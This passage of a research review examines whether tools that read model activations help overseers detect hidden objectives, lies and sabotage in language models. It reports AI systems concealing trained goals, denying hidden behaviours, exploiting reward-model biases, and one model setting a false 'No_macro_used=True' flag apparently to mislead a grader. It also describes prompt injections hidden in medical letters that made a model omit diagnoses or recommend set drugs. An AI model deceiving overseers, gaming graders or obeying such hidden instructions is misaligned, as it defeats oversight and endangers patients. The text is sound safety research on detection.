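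The most independent check in the study came from training data rather than activations. An early version of Opus 4.6 had answered an English prompt in Russian, and there were four similar cases in Chinese, Korean, Arabic and Spanish. In all five, the descriptions mentioned the right language early and almost never mentioned other foreign languages. The word "vodka" seemed to be a clue in the Russian case, but the model still answered in Russian when the researchers changed it to "champagne". The descriptions suggested that the model was fixated on the user's supposed native language. The researchers suspected that some training examples paired a prompt translated into English with a reply left in its original language, and they later found such examples. A habit of inference shared by two language models can't explain why those examples were in the training data. The discovery supports the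 general explanation but doesn't confirm what the model represented at each token.

Disagreement between methods is also hard to interpret. Denamganaï compared an NLA's descriptions of Gemma's activations with an activation oracle's answers about the same activations, and found that the two shared only a minority of their concepts. Both could still be right, because an activation contains more than a short text can report. A concept missing from one reading is therefore weak evidence against the other, but if the two readings contradict each other, at least one is wrong.

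### From checkable claims to uncheckable ones

These strategies don't cover every claim an overseer might care about. For the rest, the overseer has to decide how far to trust an activation reader based on its record on claims that can be checked.

Blank and colleagues have little confidence in a reader's uncheckable claims if most of its checkable ones are false. Denamganaï reached a similar view from the lineups, where the claims should have been the easy case.

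One could object that the two kinds of claim fail for different reasons. If an activation doesn't retain the exact name of a king from the text, a verbaliser that invents one would still be accurate about what the activation does contain. A strong suspicion might be easier to read than a minor detail. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues point out that their error rates apply only to claims about the text, not about the model's thinking. They trust themes more than details, and a suspicion of being tested is arguably closer to a theme. They also suggest that, with so few words available, describing the model's processing may help the reconstructor more than quoting the text would.

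The objection shows that the error rates could differ, but not that uncheckable claims are more accurate. They could easily be less accurate, since the warm-start summaries that the Claude verbalisers learned from were already guesses about what a model was thinking. The hint test doesn't support the objection either, because the descriptions omitted the hint's effect even though the activation contained information about it. But the descriptions left something out rather than inventing it, so the test is only weak evidence of how often the claims they do make are true.

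An overseer also investigates claims selectively. If a verbaliser produces thousands of descriptions and the overseer investigates only the most alarming, false alarms will make up a larger share of that group than of the whole. Suppose 1 in 1,000 descriptions correctly reports a plan to deceive and 5 in 1,000 report a plan that doesn't exist. Five out of six alarming descriptions are then false, even if most of the verbaliser's other claims are true.

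An overseer can therefore reasonably start from the record on checkable claims, then trust a particular kind of claim more or less depending on the evidence about that kind. The three changes in the evaluation-awareness study are a reason to put more trust in claims that Opus 4.6 recognises a test. The missed remarks in the blackmail evaluation are a reason not to assume the model hasn't recognised a test just because a description doesn't mention it. Neither result is much help in deciding whether to trust a claim that the model intends to deceive its user, which would need its own tests.

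## Do these readings help overseers find what transcripts miss?

An accurate reading is of little use to an overseer who could have learned the same thing by asking the model a few more questions. A fair test compares the same overseer with and without the reading, with equal effort put into questioning the model each time. If the overseer also asks more or better questions when given the reading, a higher success rate may come from those questions.

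Zhong, Muhamed and colleagues (2026), in *Pando*, call this problem the elicitation confounder and prove a limit on what a reading can add. Let $D$ be the answers an overseer has collected from a model, $V$ any explanation the model has given, and $W$ the output of a tool that reads its internals. The overseer wants to predict $Y$, the model's yes-or-no answer to a new input $X$. If $\text{Acc}$ is the accuracy of the best possible prediction,

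$$0\le\text{Acc}(D,V,W)-\text{Acc}(D,V)\le\sqrt{\tfrac12\,I(Y;W\mid D,V,X)}$$

The right side measures, in nats, how much information $W$ adds about $Y$ beyond what the overseer already has. If $W$ adds 0.02 nats, accuracy can rise by at most $\sqrt{0.01}=0.1$, or 10 percentage points. If the model has already explained its rule fully and honestly, $W$ adds nothing. The left side is zero because an ideal overseer can ignore a useless tool, but such a tool may still mislead a real overseer.

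### Auditing a model with a hidden objective

In *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives* (2025), Marks, Treutlein and colleagues trained a Claude model to exploit reward models, which score a model's answers during training. They first trained it on invented documents about a supposed University of Oxford study that listed 52 biases shared by all reward models. These included a preference for recipes with chocolate and an aversion to advising people to see a doctor. Further training taught the model to act on 47 of these biases and to conceal that it was doing so.

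Four human teams then investigated the model without knowing its objective. *AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026) reports that three found it. Those three had the model's weights and training data, while the fourth could only query the model, so we can't tell how much reading activations helped and how much searching the data did. When Trenton Bricken and colleagues replaced the human teams with AI agents in 2025, a sparse autoencoder helped only if its own training data included the invented documents. It may have worked mainly as a way to search those documents.

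Fraser-Taliente and colleagues repeated the audit in 2026 with an NLA and a sparse autoencoder that they had trained only on generic text. They built the auditing agent on Claude Sonnet 4.6 because that model had no knowledge of the original audit. The agent could prompt the target model in every run, and in some runs it could also use the NLA, the sparse autoencoder or a search of the target's training data.

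Each run ended with a written report, which succeeded if it established that the target knew of its reward-model biases as a documented phenomenon, for example by naming the Oxford study. A report that only listed odd habits failed. Claude Opus 4.6 graded the reports, after two researchers had graded 22 by hand and adjusted Opus's instructions until its grades matched theirs.

| Training data the agent could search | Effect of adding the NLA | Effect of adding the sparse autoencoder |
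|---|---|---|
| None | Agents could find the root cause | No reliable improvement |
| All of it | Higher success rate | No reliable improvement |
| Only the first stage, with the invented documents | No benefit | No reliable improvement |

In the last row, agents often searched for "reward model" and found the Oxford documents almost at once. Agents with all the data did worse because they mostly searched the later stages of training.

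MindStudio's *Anthropic's NLA Auditor Experiment*, a post on a software vendor's blog, gives the success rates as 12 to 15% with NLAs and under 3% without them. That is a large relative gain, but most runs with NLAs still failed. If each run independently succeeds 13% of the time, ten runs have a 75% chance of producing at least one correct report. An auditor who doesn't already know the answer would still have to work out which report was correct.

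The grading may also have favoured the NLA. An earlier rubric had undervalued reports that relied on evidence from model internals, so Fraser-Taliente and colleagues extended it to give credit for such evidence. In a typical success, the agent asked for a recipe, got one with chocolate, and found descriptions of this as a "known reward model bias" or something similar. Such a description nearly meets the rubric.

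The source of those descriptions is less clear. The verbaliser started as a copy of the target model, so its own weights may already have contained information about the Oxford study. An auditor would have found the hidden objective either way, but only a description that drew on the activation would show that the target was representing the objective at that moment. Running the same verbaliser on activations from an ordinary Haiku 3.5 would help separate the two explanations. The NLA also didn't significantly increase the number of odd habits that agents found, but mainly helped them connect a habit to the idea behind it.

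### Fifty-six models with hidden behaviours

Sheshadri and colleagues tested tools on a much wider range of targets. They trained 56 versions of Llama 3.3 70B, each with one of 14 hidden behaviours, such as flattering every user or subtly favouring Russia's interests in policy discussions. They implanted each behaviour in two ways, with example conversations or with documents describing it, and then trained the models not to confess, also in two ways.

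The investigator was an agent built on Claude Haiku 4.5. It could chat with the target and, in most conditions, use one additional tool. After writing 25,000 tokens it submitted ten guesses, and it succeeded if any of them described the hidden behaviour. The researchers ran it 16 times for each model and tool.

| Tool added to ordinary chat | Success rate |
|---|---|
| None | 35.5% |
| Text completion, with many generated prompts | 58.0% |
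| Writing the user's next message, with many generated prompts | 53.2% |
| Supplying the start of the target's reply, with many generated prompts | 51.6% |
| Summaries of conversations from another auditing agent | 30.9% |
| Steering the target towards honesty | 22.3% |

The three best tools only prompt the target model. In each, a second model writes a varied set of prompts, runs the target on them and returns the results. When the investigator wrote the prompts itself, the same techniques did no better than ordinary chat.

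The tools that used internals were the logit lens, sparse autoencoders, activation oracles and two kinds of steering. They helped most on models that learned their behaviour from documents and had the weaker training against confession, raising the average success rate from 40.2% to 46.9%. They made little difference on models trained on conversations, and they lowered the success rate by 3.5 to 3.8 percentage points on models with the stronger training against confession. Honesty steering was particularly harmful because steered models often confessed to faults they didn't have, which sent the investigator after false leads.

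Reading internals uncovered some behaviours that ordinary chat missed. One target was sceptical of AI regulation, but only when discussing specific legislation. The investigator found this in 1 of 16 runs with chat alone, 8 with a sparse autoencoder and 14 with an activation oracle. But it succeeded in 15 runs with generated text-completion prompts. For a target that gave only positive feedback to Anthropic researchers, no tool that used internals helped. Asking the target to write the user's messages helped, because it invented users who said they worked at Anthropic.

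The effort wasn't quite equal because the tools' output didn't count toward the token limit, so the generated prompts let the investigator see many more of the target's responses. The logit lens, sparse autoencoders and oracles read activations from 50 generic prompts, which might not have triggered the behaviour. The investigator also failed to use some good evidence. For a model that cheated on coding problems by hardcoding the test cases, the sparse autoencoder listed features for competitive programming, but the investigator kept asking general questions about puzzles and code.

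These results don't cover NLAs, and they may underestimate how well readings work on other models. Cooney found that Llama 3.3 70B was poor at reporting on itself, and some of the tested models may have learned a behaviour without representing it as something to hide.

### The same questions, with and without a tool

Zhong and colleagues controlled the questioning more tightly. They trained 720 copies of Gemma-2-2B, a small Google model, to follow hidden yes-or-no rules, each based on one to four of ten listed facts. In one set of rules, the models decided whether to violate a safety policy, given facts such as the level of oversight and the estimated risk. A third of the models learned to explain their true rule, a third learned to give a false explanation based on other facts, and a third got no training in explaining.

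A language model acting as overseer received the same ten questions and answers in every condition, plus the output of at most one tool. It wrote down a guess at the rule, and a second model used that guess to predict the target's answers to 90 new inputs.

| Added to the ten answers | No explanation | True explanation | False explanation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 75.0% | 73.0% | 75.0% |
| The target's own explanation | 76.4% | 81.8% | 73.1% |
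| Relevance patching | 79.7% | 79.4% | 78.7% |
| Simple gradients | 77.9% | 75.8% | 77.6% |
| Logit lens | 74.6% | 72.8% | 75.5% |
| Sparse autoencoder | 74.9% | 72.0% | 74.9% |

Asking the target worked best when its explanations were honest, but only gradient methods helped reliably when they weren't. A gradient measures how much the target's answer would change if part of the input changed slightly, and relevance patching refines this measure. Gradient methods therefore estimate which facts affect the answer, whereas the logit lens lists the words most strongly associated with an activation.

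This difference probably explains the results. Zhong and colleagues used each tool's output to score each fact, then looked at what the scores depended on. Whether the fact was part of the hidden rule explained about 56% of the variation in relevance-patching scores, but only 2% of the variation in logit lens scores. The logit lens scores depended mostly on which fact was being scored, which the overseer could already see in the prompt. The logit lens had picked up information that was in the activations but didn't show what the model used to decide.

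The gain from relevance patching grew to about 10 percentage points when the overseer had only three answers. Reading internals may therefore matter more when asking many questions is impractical or when a model could detect an investigation. However, the target was small and its rules were simple, and the study did not include NLAs or activation oracles.

### Lies that the transcript cannot reveal

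A probe for deception gives only a score, but it takes so little compute that an overseer can run it on every reply. In *Detecting Strategic Deception Using Linear Probes* (2025), Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues trained linear probes on contrasting honest and dishonest prompts. They reported catching at least 96% of deceptive replies while flagging 1% of honest ones. Cooney repeated the work and found that the released code set the threshold incorrectly. Correcting it reduced the detection rate to 73.2%.

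A probe's high detection rate doesn't show that it adds anything, because a language model that reads the transcript may catch many of the same lies. Parrack and colleagues (2025) tested this directly by comparing text monitors with and without probe scores, and found that existing probes gave only a modest gain.

Probes should help most where overseers can't detect a lie from the transcript. Kretschmar and colleagues included such cases in Liars' Bench (2025), a collection of lies that differ in what the model is lying about and why. In *Beyond Liars' Bench*, Moustafa, Feser and Mai (2026) trained probes on other datasets and tested them on four sets from Liars' Bench, using an open model from Mistral. The table gives the probes' scores at layers one-fifth and two-thirds of the way through the network. A score of 0.5 is no better than guessing.

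| What the model lies about | Probe trained on other lies | Probe trained on the same set |
|---|---|---|
| Itself, such as whether it is human, under instruction | 0.76 and 0.84 | 1.00 and 1.00 |
| Whether it knows the user's gender | 0.40 and 0.56 | 1.00 and 1.00 |
| The answer to a hazardous question | 0.64 and 0.31 | 0.75 and 0.82 |
| Whether it has hazardous knowledge | 0.14 and 0.13 | 0.94 and 0.95 |

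The scores of 0.14 and 0.13 mean that the probe usually rated honest replies as more deceptive than lies. An overseer could reverse the scores, but only after learning from labelled examples that they were backwards. The last column shows that the activations separate lies from honest replies in each set, but the separation may come from something other than dishonesty, such as the wording of a denial.

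One remedy is to use a different probe for each kind of lie. Natarajan, Jain and colleagues (2026), in *One Probe Won't Catch Them All*, found that a single general probe improved the score by 0.032, while choosing the best probe for each kind improved it by 0.108. But they chose those probes after seeing the results, and an overseer may not know what kind of lie to expect.

*Telling FIBS* instead trained larger probes on 152,980 transcripts in which the text or common knowledge exposes the lies, then tested the probes on lies the text doesn't expose. In the clearest test, two models gave the same denial of a hidden goal that only one of them had. A text monitor could do no better than chance at telling them apart, while a probe caught 94% of the lies and flagged 3% of the honest denials.

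The probes scored above 0.90 on five of eight models with hidden goals, seven of which came from Cooney's study. That is much better than the near-chance results Cooney had reported for earlier probes on trained liars. However, the median score was 0.908, and a simple form of questioning reached 0.913 without access to activations. In that method, the researchers ask the model whether it answered truthfully and compare the probabilities it gives to "Yes" and "No". The researchers also kept only lies that a monitor of the written reasoning had flagged, so the test provides little evidence about beliefs that never appear in the reasoning.

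The hidden goal may also be detectable only in some conversations. The researchers trained one model to promote a fictional cloud company to business customers and to deny doing so. The probe flagged 94% of these denials when the model was talking to a business customer, but only 2% when it was talking to a customer on the free tier, where it didn't promote the company. The researchers suggest that the model takes on a different persona with free customers, one that may in some sense believe it has no hidden goal. Even with a good probe, an audit could miss a hidden goal if it never brings out the persona that pursues it.

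In long agent tasks that included secret sabotage, the new probes did slightly better overall than text monitors. The difference was larger at a false-alarm rate of 1%. At that rate, the best probe for one large Qwen model flagged 25 to 28 percentage points more of the agent's steps after sabotage began than the text monitors did. But the text monitors saw only the agent's actions, and an overseer will often have its reasoning too.

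### Three cases from audits of Claude

Anthropic's researchers have also used NLAs on Claude models with problems that nobody had planted. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues describe three cases in which the transcript already showed that something had gone wrong, and the readings suggested a cause.

| What the transcript showed | What the readings suggested | Independent check |
|---|---|---|
| Opus 4.6 answered an English prompt in Russian | It was fixated on the user's supposed native language | Researchers found mismatched training examples |
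| Opus 4.6 reported 491 when a tool had returned 492 | It had relied on its own earlier calculation | An attribution graph supported the early calculation |
| Mythos Preview used a macro against instructions and set a flag denying it | It meant the flag to mislead a grader | None for this transcript |

The language case is the best example of a reading that helped, because the reading led the researchers to the faulty training data. A second team with only the transcripts might also have suspected the data, but nobody tested this.

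In the tool case, an automated audit had already found that Opus sometimes ignored surprising tool results. The system prompt stated that tool outputs were hidden from the user for security reasons, but it also instructed the model to report results accurately. The transcript therefore showed an unexplained discrepancy, and the readings suggested an innocent explanation for at least part of it.

The accusation in the macro case is the most serious and has the weakest support. Mythos Preview had to complete a training task without using macros, but it used one and put "No_macro_used=True" at the top of its script. Anyone who read the script could see that the flag was false, but not why the model had written it. The follow-up experiments used the prompt that rewards even numbers and a different model, Opus 4.6. They showed that Opus 4.6 can respond to a reward without mentioning it, which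 isn't evidence of what Mythos Preview intended. A more direct check would be to remove any sign of a grader from the original task and see whether Mythos Preview still adds the flag.

### Hidden instructions in medical records

Hauke, Clusmann and colleagues (2026), in *What the model knows but does not say*, tested whether an NLA could expose a medical attack that leaves the answer looking normal. They hid instructions in 50 hospital discharge letters and under 19 medical images, then gave the letters and images to Gemma-3-27B. One attack told the model to write a reassuring summary that left out every diagnosis. The other told it to recommend two particular drugs while appearing neutral. The instructions were written as either a fake style guide or a forged system message.

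The researchers ran a publicly released verbaliser on every token of the model's answer. A second language model then read either the verbaliser's descriptions or the answer and judged whether someone had manipulated the original model.

| Attack | Hidden in | Form | Detected in the readings | Detected in the answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Leave out diagnoses | Letter | Style guide | 98% | 4% |
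| Leave out diagnoses | Letter | Forged message | 90% | 2% |
| Leave out diagnoses | Image | Style guide | 95% | 21% |
| Leave out diagnoses | Image | Forged message | 79% | 32% |
| Recommend drugs | Letter | Style guide | 78% | 24% |
| Recommend drugs | Letter | Forged message | 14% | 0% |
| Recommend drugs | Image | Style guide | 95% | 53% |
| Recommend drugs | Image | Forged message | 79% | 21% |

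The judge flagged at most 5% of cases with no hidden instruction. It did worst on the drug attack that used a forged message in a letter. This attack worked every time, with all 50 answers recommending nifedipine, one of the chosen drugs. On Llama 3.3 70B, the judge caught at least 98% of the attacks that removed diagnoses from letters, but it flagged the forged drug message in only 12% of cases, the same rate as for unaltered letters.

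The study compares the readings only with the model's answer, not the whole transcript. The hidden instruction is in the model's input, so an overseer could find it by reading the discharge letter. The verbaliser may have recovered part of that text from the activations (text inversion), in which case the readings would be an indirect way of checking the input. Hauke and colleagues kept the input from the judge because a language model that reads it might obey the hidden instruction. That is a practical reason to prefer readings, but testing them against an input monitor that is well protected from such instructions would show how much they add.

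In a second experiment, the model received 20 unsafe medical requests and 20 harmless ones. It refused 14 of the unsafe requests and complied with the other six. Descriptions of its activations on the requests mentioned a safety concern for 11 of the 14 it refused, all six unsafe requests it complied with, and none of the harmless ones. An overseer can see from the request that it is unsafe, but the transcript wouldn't show that the model had represented a safety concern before it complied.

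### What reaches a person

An NLA generates about 500 tokens to describe each activation, so its descriptions of a full 10,000-token transcript would run to about 3.75 million words. A person reading 250 words a minute would need about 250 hours to read them all, and over an hour to read just 50, the number Fraser-Taliente and colleagues sampled when they measured evaluation awareness. They consider it infeasible to run an NLA on every token a model produces during reinforcement learning.

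Sampling makes the task manageable but can miss content that appears at only a few positions. If a model represents a plan at 20 of 4,000 positions, a random sample of 50 has a 78% chance of missing it. A 90% chance of including it would take about 460 descriptions, or 230,000 tokens of text. Overseers can improve their chances by choosing positions where useful content tends to appear. In the repeated audit, for example, mentions of reward-model bias were most common at the token that introduces the assistant's reply. A probe that takes little compute could also scan every position and select a few for the NLA to describe.

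In most of these studies, a language model reads the descriptions and reports a verdict. A person who sees only that verdict relies on the verbaliser, the choice of positions and the grader. An error in any of them can hide a real problem or suggest one that doesn't exist.

The overseer also has to choose a threshold for raising an alarm, and a probe with a good overall score can still miss many deceptive transcripts at a strict threshold. *AgentDecept* (2026) describes a probe for false statements by AI agents that scored 0.979 overall. It caught 56.8% of the deceptive transcripts when the threshold was set to flag 2% of ordinary turns, but only 18.9% at 1%. The agents ran on Gemini, but the probe read the activations of a different model, GLM-4.7-Flash, as that model processed their transcripts. The probe therefore couldn't have detected anything that Gemini represented but left out of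 the text.

Suppose 100 of 100,000 transcripts are deceptive, and these rates apply to whole transcripts. A reviewer would receive about 2,055 alarms at the looser threshold, 57 of them correct, and about 1,018 at the stricter one, 19 of them correct. The stricter threshold would halve the number of alarms but miss two thirds of the deceptive transcripts that the looser one catches. False alarms are more likely in long transcripts because each turn can trigger one. With a 2% false-alarm rate per turn and independent errors, a third of honest 20-turn transcripts would trigger at least one.

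There is little evidence about how well people use readings. Language models acted as the overseer in the large auditing benchmark, the test with hidden rules, and Denamganaï's lineups. In the medical study, two physicians judged 234 of the model's answers but none of the NLA's descriptions. They flagged almost none of the summaries with missing diagnoses, so that attack would probably get past a human reader too. Two researchers graded descriptions and audit reports by hand for Fraser-Taliente and colleagues, but they did it to check an automated grader, not to test whether readings improved their own judgement.

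The human teams in the 2025 audit come closest to a test of whether readings help, but the successful teams differed from the unsuccessful one in more than their access to activations. Such audits are also hard to repeat, because people who have learned the answer can't investigate the same model again. A large set of models with different hidden behaviours would solve this problem. Each person could audit some models with readings and others without, under the same time limit, and researchers could compare how often people succeeded in each case.
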